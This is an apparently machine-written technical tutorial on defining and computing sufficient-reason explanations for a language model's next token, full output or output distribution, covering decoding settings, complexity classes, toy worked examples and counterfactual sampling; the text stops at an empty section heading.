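# Explaining a language model's next token, full output or output distribution: definitions, complexity and evidence about goals

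## How a language model writes text and what a sufficient reason is

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In a chatbot, the model extends the user's prompt one small piece at a time. When a reply surprises people, they may ask why the model wrote it. Researchers in explainable AI have made one version of that question precise by asking which parts of the input are enough to determine the output. They did this for classifiers, which read an input and return one label from a short list. That label is clearly the output, but a language model's output could mean one word, the whole reply, or the range of replies the model could have given.

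### From a prompt to a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. It normally stops when it picks a special end token. Such a model is autoregressive, meaning that it gives a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and all tokens written so far.

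Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for one complete continuation, end token included. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a full sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. If each token in a 100-token reply has probability 0.9, the whole reply has probability $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000.

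The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A user asks for the complete lyrics of a recent song. The first token of the model's reply is "Sorry" with probability 0.5, "I" with probability 0.4 and "Here" with probability 0.1. Suppose that every reply beginning with "Sorry" or "I" declines the request and every reply beginning with "Here" supplies the lyrics. Then the model declines with probability 0.9, even if every individual wording of the refusal is rare.

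That figure assumes that the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so the prompt fully determines the text. Here the reply always starts with "Sorry", and the output does not reveal the one-in-ten chance of getting the lyrics. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable reply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that greedy choices are only locally optimal, and a very probable text can start with a less probable token. Suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.5 and the greedy continuation after it has probability 0.4, because the model has many ways to go on apologising. Suppose also that "I" has probability 0.4 and one particular continuation after it has probability 0.7. Greedy decoding then writes a reply of probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and misses one of probability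 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

A setting called temperature provides options between the two. With temperature $T$, the software draws from probabilities proportional to $p(v)^{1/T}$ for each token $v$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and very high values make all tokens almost equally likely. In the lyrics example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the three probabilities to about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the model declines 98 times in 100. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19, and it declines 81 times in 100. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $p = 0.9$ it would remove "Here", and the model would always decline.

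The network is the same in all these cases, so a statement about what a model "would write" is incomplete without the decoding settings. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for bounding the probability that a model's output meets a requirement, treats the settings as part of the distribution it analyzes. This approach also covers greedy decoding, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes as the distribution that puts all its probability on one token.

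In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but on a real server the output can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which changes the tokens' scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. Some providers do not offer temperature 0 at all. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 fail if they set temperature to anything but its default. Results about greedy decoding therefore describe an idealised model more often than the one a customer uses.

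Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so every later probability depends on it. Once the model has written "Sorry", for example, the rest of a refusal is very likely to follow, even if a refusal was unlikely before. An explanation of the fifth token must therefore either take the first four as given or explain them too. This choice doesn't arise for a classifier, which stops once it has produced a label.

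### Three explanation targets

Suppose the model answers the lyrics request with "Sorry, I can't share the full text." We could ask why the reply opens with "Sorry", why the model gave exactly this reply, or, after trying the prompt many times, why the model declines nine times in ten. The explanation target, meaning the thing to be explained, is one token in the first question, one full sequence in the second, and a distribution over full sequences in the third.

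The third person's target comes in two versions. The output distribution lists the probability of every full sequence that could follow the prompt. This list is too long to read, so people group the sequences under labels, here "declines" and "supplies the lyrics", and add up the probabilities in each group. These sums form the outcome distribution, which is 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) write the grouping as a function from strings to events and warn that it is not always natural. For example, if the events are heads and tails, it is unclear where the string "probably heads" belongs.

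A change to the prompt can affect one target but not another. If adding "please" to the lyrics request moves the probabilities to 0.3 for "Sorry", 0.6 for "I" and 0.1 for "Here", the most probable first word changes but the refusal rate stays at 90%. If adding "for my music class" instead moves them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, greedy decoding still starts with "Sorry", but the refusal rate falls from 90% to 60%. An explanation of the first word would leave out the music class, which someone asking about the refusal rate needs to know about.

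Real refusals vary in this way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Because those 20 responses were sampled at four temperatures, they come from four output distributions and do not estimate any one of them. Across seeds at a fixed temperature, 5 to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the variation at temperature 0 is noise in the labelling. The results also depend on how the judge groups responses. For one of the models,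 a different judge raised the share of prompts with changing labels from 27% to 32%.

Many commercial models write out reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning is part of the full sequence even when the user never sees it. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the interface omits the reasoning text by default. The same page describes safety classifiers that can decline a request separately from anything the language model writes, so explaining such a refusal requires explaining the classifier.

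### Sufficient reasons for a classifier

Let $f$ be a classifier that reads $n$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a label $f(x)$. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the standard definition of a sufficient reason. A set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason for $f(x)$ if keeping the features in $S$ at their values in $x$ guarantees the label $f(x)$, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features always qualifies, so small sets are the interesting ones.

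The word "whatever" is strict. A single freak input can disqualify a set that works in every ordinary case, and the reasons that survive tend to be large. Hence a softer version. $S$ is a δ-sufficient reason if

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on $S$. In words, someone keeps the features in $S$, redraws the rest at random, and finds the same label with probability at least δ. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call such a set δ-relevant.

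A three-feature rule that they use as an illustration is small enough to work through by hand. Read it as a filter on requests. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the user has an account, $x_2 = 1$ if the user has confirmed their age, and $x_3 = 1$ if the request contains a restricted term. The filter approves a request if the user has both an account and a confirmed age, or if there is no restricted term:

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee \neg x_3.$$

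A user with an account and a confirmed age sends two requests, one with a restricted term and one without. The filter approves both. The table gives the probability of approval when some features keep their values and a fair coin sets each of the others.

| Features kept | Request with a restricted term (1, 1, 1) | Request without one (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| $x_1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
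| $x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

For the request with a restricted term, the account and the confirmed age together are a sufficient reason. Either one alone is a 0.75-sufficient reason. The same column shows that keeping more features can make the explained label less likely. With nothing kept, approval has probability 0.625; with the restricted term kept, it falls to 0.25, because that term counts against approval. Bassan and colleagues call this a lack of monotonicity. Under the strict definition, however, adding features to a sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient.

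### What replaces the rest of the input

The table replaces the features that are not kept with fair coin flips. The replacement distribution supplies these new values, and different choices of it give different explanations of the same decision. Wäldchen and colleagues make all values equally likely. Bassan and colleagues also consider arbitrary distributions, distributions in which the features are independent, and empirical distributions drawn from a finite set of recorded inputs.

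Suppose that only 1% of requests contain a restricted term and the other two coins stay fair. With nothing kept, the filter now approves with probability 1 − 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.9925. The empty set is now a 0.99-sufficient reason, meaning that the filter approves nearly everything, so approval needs no special explanation. This may be a fair account of how the filter behaves in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't explain why a request with a restricted term got through.

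Correlation between features also matters. If only account holders can confirm their age, then $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, and the confirmed age alone gives approval with probability 1. It is still not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because the strict definition also counts the impossible user with a confirmed age and no account. The strict definition and the case δ = 1 coincide only when the replacement distribution gives every input some probability. This issue is hard to avoid with text, because replacing the unkept words with random words from the vocabulary produces mostly gibberish, and a model's behaviour on gibberish may be weak evidence of its behaviour on sentences.

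### Smallest reasons and irreducible ones

People generally want short explanations, but "short" has two meanings. A smallest reason has the fewest features of any reason for that decision. A subset-minimal reason contains no smaller reason. In the filter example, when the request has no restricted term, $\{x_3\}$ is a smallest sufficient reason, with one feature. The pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is subset-minimal because neither feature suffices alone, but it is not a smallest reason because it has two features. Both explanations are correct, but the first is that the request was harmless and the second is that the user had the right credentials.

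For strict sufficient reasons, a simple procedure finds a subset-minimal one. It starts with all the features, drops them one at a time, and puts a feature back whenever the label is no longer guaranteed. This procedure can fail for probabilistic sufficient reasons. For example, suppose a classifier has two features, each with three equally likely values, and outputs 1 when both features equal 1 or neither does. For the input (1, 1), keeping both features preserves the label with probability 1, keeping either one alone preserves it with probability 1/3, and keeping none preserves it with probability 5/9. At δ = 0.5, the pair is sufficient but neither feature alone is, so the procedure stops at the pair. The empty set is also sufficient, so the pair is not subset-minimal.

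### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems, including finding or checking such reasons, by how the work required grows with the size of the input. Anyone can list the filter's eight possible inputs, but a classifier with 300 yes-or-no features has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) illustrates four of the classes with questions about a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates like the filter. The table extends this scheme to eight classes. Where a question splits the inputs into two groups, the first group is $x_3$ and the second is $x_1$ and $x_2$.

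| Class | What belongs to it | Example problem | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length | Does the circuit output 1 on this input? | For (1, 1, 1), yes |
| NP | Questions where a short, quickly checkable certificate proves every "yes" | Does any input give 1? | Yes |
| coNP | Questions where such a certificate proves every "no" | Does every input give 1? | No: (0, 0, 1) gives 0 |
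| Σ2p | Questions that ask for a choice that works against every possible response | Does some setting of the first group give 1 for every setting of the second? | Yes: $x_3 = 0$ |
| #P | Counting problems, whose answer is the number of certificates | How many inputs give 1? | 5 |
| PP | Questions of whether more than half of all candidates pass a quick check | Do most inputs give 1? | Yes: 5 of 8 |
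| NP^PP | Searches for a candidate that passes a PP test | Does some setting of the first group give 1 for most settings of the second? | Yes: $x_3 = 0$ |
| PP^PP | Questions of whether more than half of all candidates pass a PP test | Do most settings of the first group give 1 for most settings of the second? | No: one of two |

A superscript means that the algorithm may call a subroutine that answers any question in the superscript's class in one step. Darwiche gives the order NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PP^PP, where each class contains the one before it.

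Checking whether a set is a strict sufficient reason is a coNP problem, because a single counterexample proves that it is not. Checking whether a set is a δ-sufficient reason has the form of a PP problem, because it tests whether a share of inputs reaches a threshold. Finding a small δ-sufficient reason adds a search to that test, and Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the NP in NP^PP to the search and the PP to the threshold test.

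A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in the class. Hardness is a worst-case result. Under standard assumptions, it means that no algorithm is both fast and correct on every instance, but it doesn't establish how hard a typical instance is. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the threshold test to inputs whose true probability is extremely close to δ. When the probability is further from δ, random sampling gives the answer quickly. Darwiche describes programs that solve many instances of these problems by first translating them into circuits from which the answer is easy to read, though the translation does not always succeed. Finding out whether a particular model and prompt make an easy or a hard instance requires studying that model and prompt.

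## Formal definitions for a token, a full sequence and a distribution

A δ-sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is a set of features that, when held fixed, usually preserves the label as the other features change. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over finite strings, from which each call draws one string. Because a language model returns no label, adapting the definition means choosing what else must stay the same: the most probable token, the probability of a particular text, or the distribution itself. The five adaptations below, labelled (a) to (e), make different choices, and some closely resemble published definitions.

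In all the definitions, $x$ is the original prompt, $S$ is the set of prompt tokens to keep, and $z$ is a prompt that agrees with $x$ on $S$ and takes its other tokens from the replacement distribution. $P_S$ and $E_S$ are the probability and the average over such prompts. The model's probabilities $p$ include the effect of the decoding settings.

### A toy model with two prompt bits

Readers can check every definition by hand on a small invented model. The model takes a two-bit prompt, here (1, 1), and writes three tokens. The first token is a or b, with probability 1/2 each. The second token is the same letter if the first bit is 1 and the other letter if it is 0. The third token is a full stop if the second bit is 1 and an exclamation mark if it is 0.

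| Prompt | Possible texts, each with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "aa." and "bb." |
| (1, 0) | "aa!" and "bb!" |
| (0, 1) | "ab." and "ba." |
| (0, 0) | "ab!" and "ba!" |

A fair coin sets every bit that $S$ does not keep.

### One token under greedy decoding

Let $g(z, y_{<t})$ be the most probable next token after the prompt $z$ and the already generated tokens $y_{<t}$. Under definition (a), $S$ is a δ-sufficient reason for the greedy token if

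$$P_S\big(g(z, y_{<t}) = g(x, y_{<t})\big) \ge \delta.$$

The tokens $y_{<t}$ form a held-fixed prefix. They stay as they were even if the redrawn prompt would never have produced them.

Suppose the toy model's software breaks ties in favour of "a". The first token is "a" for every prompt, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for it. With the first token held fixed, the second token is "a" whenever bit 1 is 1, so bit 1 is a sufficient reason for the second token. If no bits are kept, the second token stays the same half the time. Any sufficient reason for the third token must include bit 2.

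Bit 1 controls only whether the two letters match, so it affects the second letter only when the prefix, here the first letter, is held fixed. If the software instead samples a new first letter for every redrawn prompt, the second letter is "a" half the time under all four prompts.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) discusses the same choice for attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it explains the output. For example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The first three French words help to predict "noir", but the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. If an attribution method can credit both the prompt and the generated words, much of the credit can go to the French words. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from this that the prompt mattered little.

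Definition (a) allows only prompt tokens in the reason. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) also allows earlier words of the text. Its method looks for the smallest subset of the context from which the model would still predict the same word. When GPT-2 predicted "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling on the death penalty, this subset was "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

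Vafa and colleagues also treat missing words differently. Definition (a) redraws the missing words many times and counts how often the most probable token stays the same. Vafa and colleagues average the model's probabilities over the missing words, then find the most probable token. Suppose there are three equally likely redrawn prompts. Two give "Sorry" probability 0.51 and "Here" 0.49, and the third gives "Sorry" 0.01 and "Here" 0.99. "Sorry" is the most probable token for two of the three prompts, so the reason satisfies definition (a) at δ = 0.6. But the average probability of "Here" is 0.66, so the reason fails Vafa and colleagues' test.

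Computing that average exactly is impractical, so Vafa and colleagues give the model the incomplete context directly. An ordinary model predicts poorly from such contexts. For example, when GPT-2 was given only the word "the" at a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Further training on texts with randomly dropped words fixed this.

### The probability of one token or one text

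When software samples its tokens, the text $y$ that a user sees need not be the most probable one. An explanation can still ask what kept that text likely. Definition (b) sets a floor τ for its probability and requires

$$P_S\big(p(y \mid z) \ge \tau\big) \ge \delta.$$

For a single token, $p(y_t \mid z, y_{<t})$ replaces $p(y \mid z)$. The threshold τ sets how likely the text must remain, and δ sets how many of the redrawn prompts must keep it that likely. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) gives a similar definition for models that output a number, in which the kept features must hold the output close to its original value with high probability. Definition (b) is more permissive because it lets the text become more likely.

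Definition (c) uses an average instead of a floor:

$$E_S\big[p(y \mid z)\big] \ge \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of getting exactly $y$ when we redraw the rest of the prompt and then run the model once.

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, compare the same two approaches for classifiers, counting how often the decision stays the same and averaging the classifier's probability. They prefer the average, partly because a count treats a classifier that is barely over its decision threshold like one that is 99% confident. But an average also loses information, because an average of 0.5 can mean that every redrawn prompt gives the text probability 0.5, or that half of them guarantee the text and half rule it out.

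For the text "aa." and the prompt (1, 1), the toy model gives these values.

| Bits kept | Share of redrawn prompts that give "aa." probability 0.5 or more | Average probability of "aa." |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0.5 |
| bit 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| bit 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| none | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With τ = 0.5 and any δ above 0.5, definition (b) requires both bits. Under definition (c), the average never exceeds 0.5, so at δ = 0.6 no set of bits, including the whole prompt, is a reason for "aa.". This cannot happen with a classifier, because keeping the full input always reproduces the label. With a language model, keeping the whole prompt reproduces only $p(y \mid x)$, which may be low. The earlier 100-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so it has no reason at any ordinary δ.

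The empty set can qualify as a sufficient reason even when the whole prompt does not. Suppose the prompt is a single bit, and the model writes a certain text with probability 0.1 if the bit is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. The user's bit is 1, and the model writes the text anyway. The text's average probability is 0.1 if we keep the bit and 0.5 if we keep nothing, so at δ = 0.5 only the empty set is a sufficient reason. This result reflects the fact that the model often writes this text and the user's prompt made it less likely, but few people would expect a "sufficient reason" to behave this way.

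One fix is to require the average to be at least a fraction $\delta$ of the original probability, so that $E_S[p(y \mid z)] \ge \delta\, p(y \mid x)$. The whole prompt then always qualifies. For "aa.", the ratio of the average to the original probability is 1 with both bits, 0.5 with either bit alone and 0.25 with neither. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck instead ask for the set of at most $k$ features with the highest average. Such a set always exists, but its average may be low. In the toy model with $k = 1$, it is either bit, with an average of 0.25. Definition (b) has a similar problem, because a floor above $p(y \mid x)$ also rules out the whole prompt.

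Both definitions score the original text under new prompts, without generating new text. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes one response for each prompt, which under top-p sampling is the most frequent of 500 attempts. It then puts that response's tokens back into the context and records the probability the model assigns to each. Nguyen points out that generating a new text after changing the prompt would answer a different question.

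### Events and whole distributions

Many questions concern a kind of reply and not its exact wording. Let $A$ be a set of full sequences, such as all refusals, and let $p(A \mid z)$ be the sum of their probabilities. Definition (d) requires

$$P_S\big(p(A \mid z) \ge \tau\big) \ge \delta.$$

In the toy model, the first two tokens match with probability 1 if bit 1 is 1 and probability 0 otherwise. Bit 1 alone is therefore a sufficient reason for this event, although explaining the text "aa." requires both bits.

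Definition (d) guards against a fall in probability but not a rise. Suppose the text contains an a with probability 0.5 under the prompt (1, 1) and with probability 1 whenever bit 1 is 0. With τ = 0.5, the empty set is a sufficient reason. But the empty set doesn't explain why only half of the texts contain an a, because it omits bit 1, whose value keeps the probability below 1.

Definition (e) covers changes in both directions. It requires the whole output distribution to stay within ε of the original:

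$$P_S\big(D(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid z)) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge \delta.$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the differences over all texts:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A \big|p(A \mid x) - p(A \mid z)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid z)\big|.$$

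Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid z)},$$

which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. No two prompts of the toy model share a text, so changing either bit gives a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence. For any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.5, the output distribution needs both bits.

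The lyrics request from the previous section is a less extreme example. Adding "please" moves the first word's distribution by a total variation distance of 0.2 and leaves the refusal rate unchanged. Adding "for my music class" changes the probabilities of "Sorry", "I" and "Here" from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The distance is 0.3 both for the first word and for the split between refusing and complying.

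KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For the change in refusal rate from 0.9 to 0.6, it is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. It is infinite if even one text has positive probability under the original prompt and zero probability under the new one. Top-p sampling can cause this by removing improbable tokens, even if the text is so rare that the total variation distance barely changes.

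Comparing one reply to the original prompt with one reply to a changed prompt cannot show whether the change affected the output distribution. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that the replies may differ by chance alone, so they test whether the two output distributions are equal. For example, two runs of the toy model on the same prompt disagree half the time.

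### Averaging over sampling noise or fixing it

Definitions (b) to (e) average over the sampler's randomness. Someone investigating a single reply may instead want to know what the model would have written if the prompt had been different but the sampler's random draws had been the same.

This question makes sense because sampling software gets its randomness from outside the network. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes the sampler as a deterministic function of the next-token distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. Once the list $u$ of random draws is fixed, the full sequence is a function $F(z, u)$ of the prompt, and the classifier definition applies without change:

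$$P_S\big(F(z, u) = F(x, u)\big) \ge \delta.$$

The whole prompt always qualifies.

Suppose the toy model wrote "aa." for the prompt (1, 1). The prompt doesn't affect the first letter's distribution, so the same draws produce a first letter of a for every prompt. If bit 1 had been 0, the same draws would certainly have given "ab.", while new draws would give "ab." or "ba." with equal probability. With the draws fixed, the model still writes "aa." with probability 1 if both bits are kept, 0.5 if one is and 0.25 if neither is. These probabilities are double the averages from definition (c), because the first letter is now always a, while new draws make it a only half the time.

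Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built such a sampler for real models. It uses the Gumbel-max method, which draws a separate random number $U_v$ from the Gumbel distribution for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and picks

$$\arg\max_v \big(\ln p(v \mid z, y_{<t}) + U_v\big).$$

This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. To find out what the model would have generated with a different prompt or earlier token, the software makes that change, recomputes the probabilities and adds the same random numbers as before. Restarting the random number generator from the same seed is not enough if the new input has a different number of tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state at every step.

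In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island but loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original draws, it followed the old wording for longer, but Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. So the name affected the plot, although one example can't show how often such a small change matters. Chatzi and colleagues also replaced random tokens in replies to 2,000 user questions. On average, the rewritten text stayed closer to the original when the sampler reused its draws.

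Fixing the draws can also reveal effects that don't show up in a comparison of groups. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model generate fictional census records and then changed each person's sex. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, but after the change, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

If nobody saved the random draws, they have to be inferred. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample random numbers that are consistent with the observed text and reuse them. Because many sets of numbers fit the same text, the method produces a range of alternative texts. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study changes to the model itself, and found that changes meant to affect only gender also altered unrelated completions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the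 recovered numbers to adjust how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

All of these results depend on how the sampler works, which the model's probabilities do not determine. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two mechanisms can produce the same output distributions, before and after any change, and still differ in what would have happened in a particular case. The lyrics example shows how large this difference can be when the reply began with "I" and we ask how it would have begun if the user had added "for my music class". One common type of sampler divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. The table compares two orderings of these segments with the Gumbel-max method.

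| Sampler | "Sorry" | "I" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, tokens in the order "Sorry", "I", "Here" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One number, tokens in the order "I", "Sorry", "Here" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| A new, independent draw | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the first row, "I" means the number fell between 0.5 and 0.9. After the change, "I" occupies only the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6 and "Here" occupies the rest of that range, so "Here" is three times as likely as "I". Swapping two tokens in the list turns a probable "Here" into a probable "Sorry" without changing the network or its probabilities.

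Chatzi and colleagues chose the Gumbel-max method because it has counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if the original has become less likely relative to it. For example, if the sampler picked A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will still pick A when the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. This guarantee can fail under top-p sampling. Chatzi and colleagues also cite work arguing that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. If the deployed sampler and its random draws were recorded, they determine what the same draws would have produced under different probabilities. Otherwise the answer depends partly on an assumption about the sampler, and an average over the noise is a safer basis for statements about the model.

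### Which definitions imply which

Each implication in the table holds for the same set $S$ and, except where a new threshold is given, the same δ. All follow directly from the definitions except the last, which is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

| If $S$ is a reason in this sense | then it is also a reason in this sense | because |
|---|---|---|
| (e), total variation distance at most ε | (d), for every event $A$, with τ = $p(A \mid x)$ − ε | no event's probability can change by more than ε |
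| (b), for a text $y$ | (d), for any event that includes $y$, with the same τ | the event is at least as probable as the text |
| (b), for a text $y$ | (b), for each token of $y$ with the earlier ones held fixed, with the same τ | a product of probabilities is never larger than one of its factors |
| (b), for a token, with τ above 1/2 | (a), for that token | a token with more than half the probability is the most probable |
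| (b), for a text $y$ | (c), with threshold τδ | a share δ of the prompts contributes at least τ each |
| (e), KL divergence at most 2ε² | (e), total variation distance at most ε | Pinsker's inequality |

The reverse implications generally fail. Bit 1 is a reason for the matching letters but not for "aa.". A token can remain the greedy choice while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, as long as every other token has less. For the step from (c) back to (b), Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck proved a partial converse for classifiers, and it carries over because $p(y \mid z)$ is also a number between 0 and 1. If $U$ is an upper limit on $p(y \mid z)$ for prompts that keep $S$, and $U$ is greater than τ, then

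$$P_S\big(p(y \mid z) \ge \tau\big) \ge \frac{E_S[p(y \mid z)] - \tau}{U - \tau}.$$

In the toy model with bit 1 kept and τ = 0.2, the right side is (0.25 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), or about 0.17. The true share is 0.5, so the bound is correct but loose.

The guarantee in the first row of the table is empty for improbable texts, so a reason for the whole distribution may not be a reason for every text in it. With ε = 0.05, the lower bound on a text's probability is negative if that probability was originally below 0.05. A change to the prompt could make one particular 100-token reply impossible and shift the output distribution by only 1 part in 38,000. Preserving the distribution approximately therefore protects the probability of common kinds of reply, but not of any individual long one.

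Under greedy decoding with δ = 1, a set is a sufficient reason for the text exactly when it is a sufficient reason for every token with the earlier tokens held fixed. If the set guarantees the first token, then the second given the first, and so on, it guarantees the whole text. Conversely, a set that guarantees the text guarantees each of these steps. The union of sufficient reasons for all the tokens is therefore a sufficient reason for the text. In the toy model, the tokens' reasons are the empty set, bit 1 and bit 2, and their union is the whole prompt. In other models the union may be larger than necessary, because one token can have several alternative reasons. The argument fails at a lower δ, because adding prompt tokens to a probabilistic reason can make it insufficient.

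### Grouping texts by meaning

Definition (d) needs a set of texts that count as the event, and an outcome distribution needs a label for every text. Formally, a grouping is a function φ from full sequences to labels. The probability of label $k$ is

$$p_\varphi(k \mid x) = \sum_{y:\, \varphi(y) = k} p(y \mid x).$$

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) construct outcome distributions for multiple-choice questions by using a second language model to extract the final answer from each continuation. They then add up the probabilities for each answer.

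Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example of grouping phrases by meaning. One prompt leads to "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information gives 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and that meaning has probability 0.60 for both prompts. If the remaining 0.40 is distributed the same way for both prompts, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25 before grouping and 0 afterwards. Grouping never increases this distance, so a reason for the output distribution is also a reason for every outcome distribution made from it by grouping.

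The analyst has to supply the grouping, because the model's probabilities do not contain one. Dixon notes that two defensible groupings can produce different results from the same distribution. In the toy model, three groupings give different explanations for the same prompt, and all three are correct. The explanation is bit 1 if the texts are grouped by whether their letters match, and bit 2 if they are grouped by punctuation. If they are grouped by first letter, no part of the prompt is needed.

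Dixon puts texts that fit no label in a separate category, reports that category's size, and rescales the other probabilities to add up to one. In Dixon's example, these texts make up 5% of responses, so rescaling raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.60 to 0.63.

Some methods need no labels but still need a measure of similarity. Rauba and colleagues convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare the similarity among the original replies with the similarity between those replies and the replies to a changed prompt. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeat the comparison after shuffling the replies between the two groups. If the test finds no difference, the two output distributions may still differ in ways that this measure of similarity did not detect.

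Grouping also affects what should carry over when someone holds the sampling noise fixed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what the model would have done if it had met a lion in a jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise makes "2" more likely again, even though it is now the reckless choice. The paper's method instead labels each action as cautious or courageous and infers noise for the label, which makes cautious actions more likely in the jungle.

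This helps only if caution was the relevant feature of the first choice. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that too few categories leave out important differences and too many are hard to interpret. When people define the categories, they rely on expert judgment to strike this balance. A language model can propose the categories instead, but someone still has to decide whether they suit the question. Dixon's procedure fixes the grouping in advance and tests it on new cases, so nobody can adjust the labels after seeing which ones give the preferred answer.

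## Complexity results for a single token and a full sequence

With greedy decoding and a fixed prefix, a language model acts as a classifier that reads the prompt and returns one token from a fixed list. Theorems about explaining a classifier's decision therefore apply to a single token, as long as they cover the type of network that produces it. Explaining a full text takes more work because the network runs once per token, and each run can depend on the prompt in a different way.

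### Explaining one decision of a circuit

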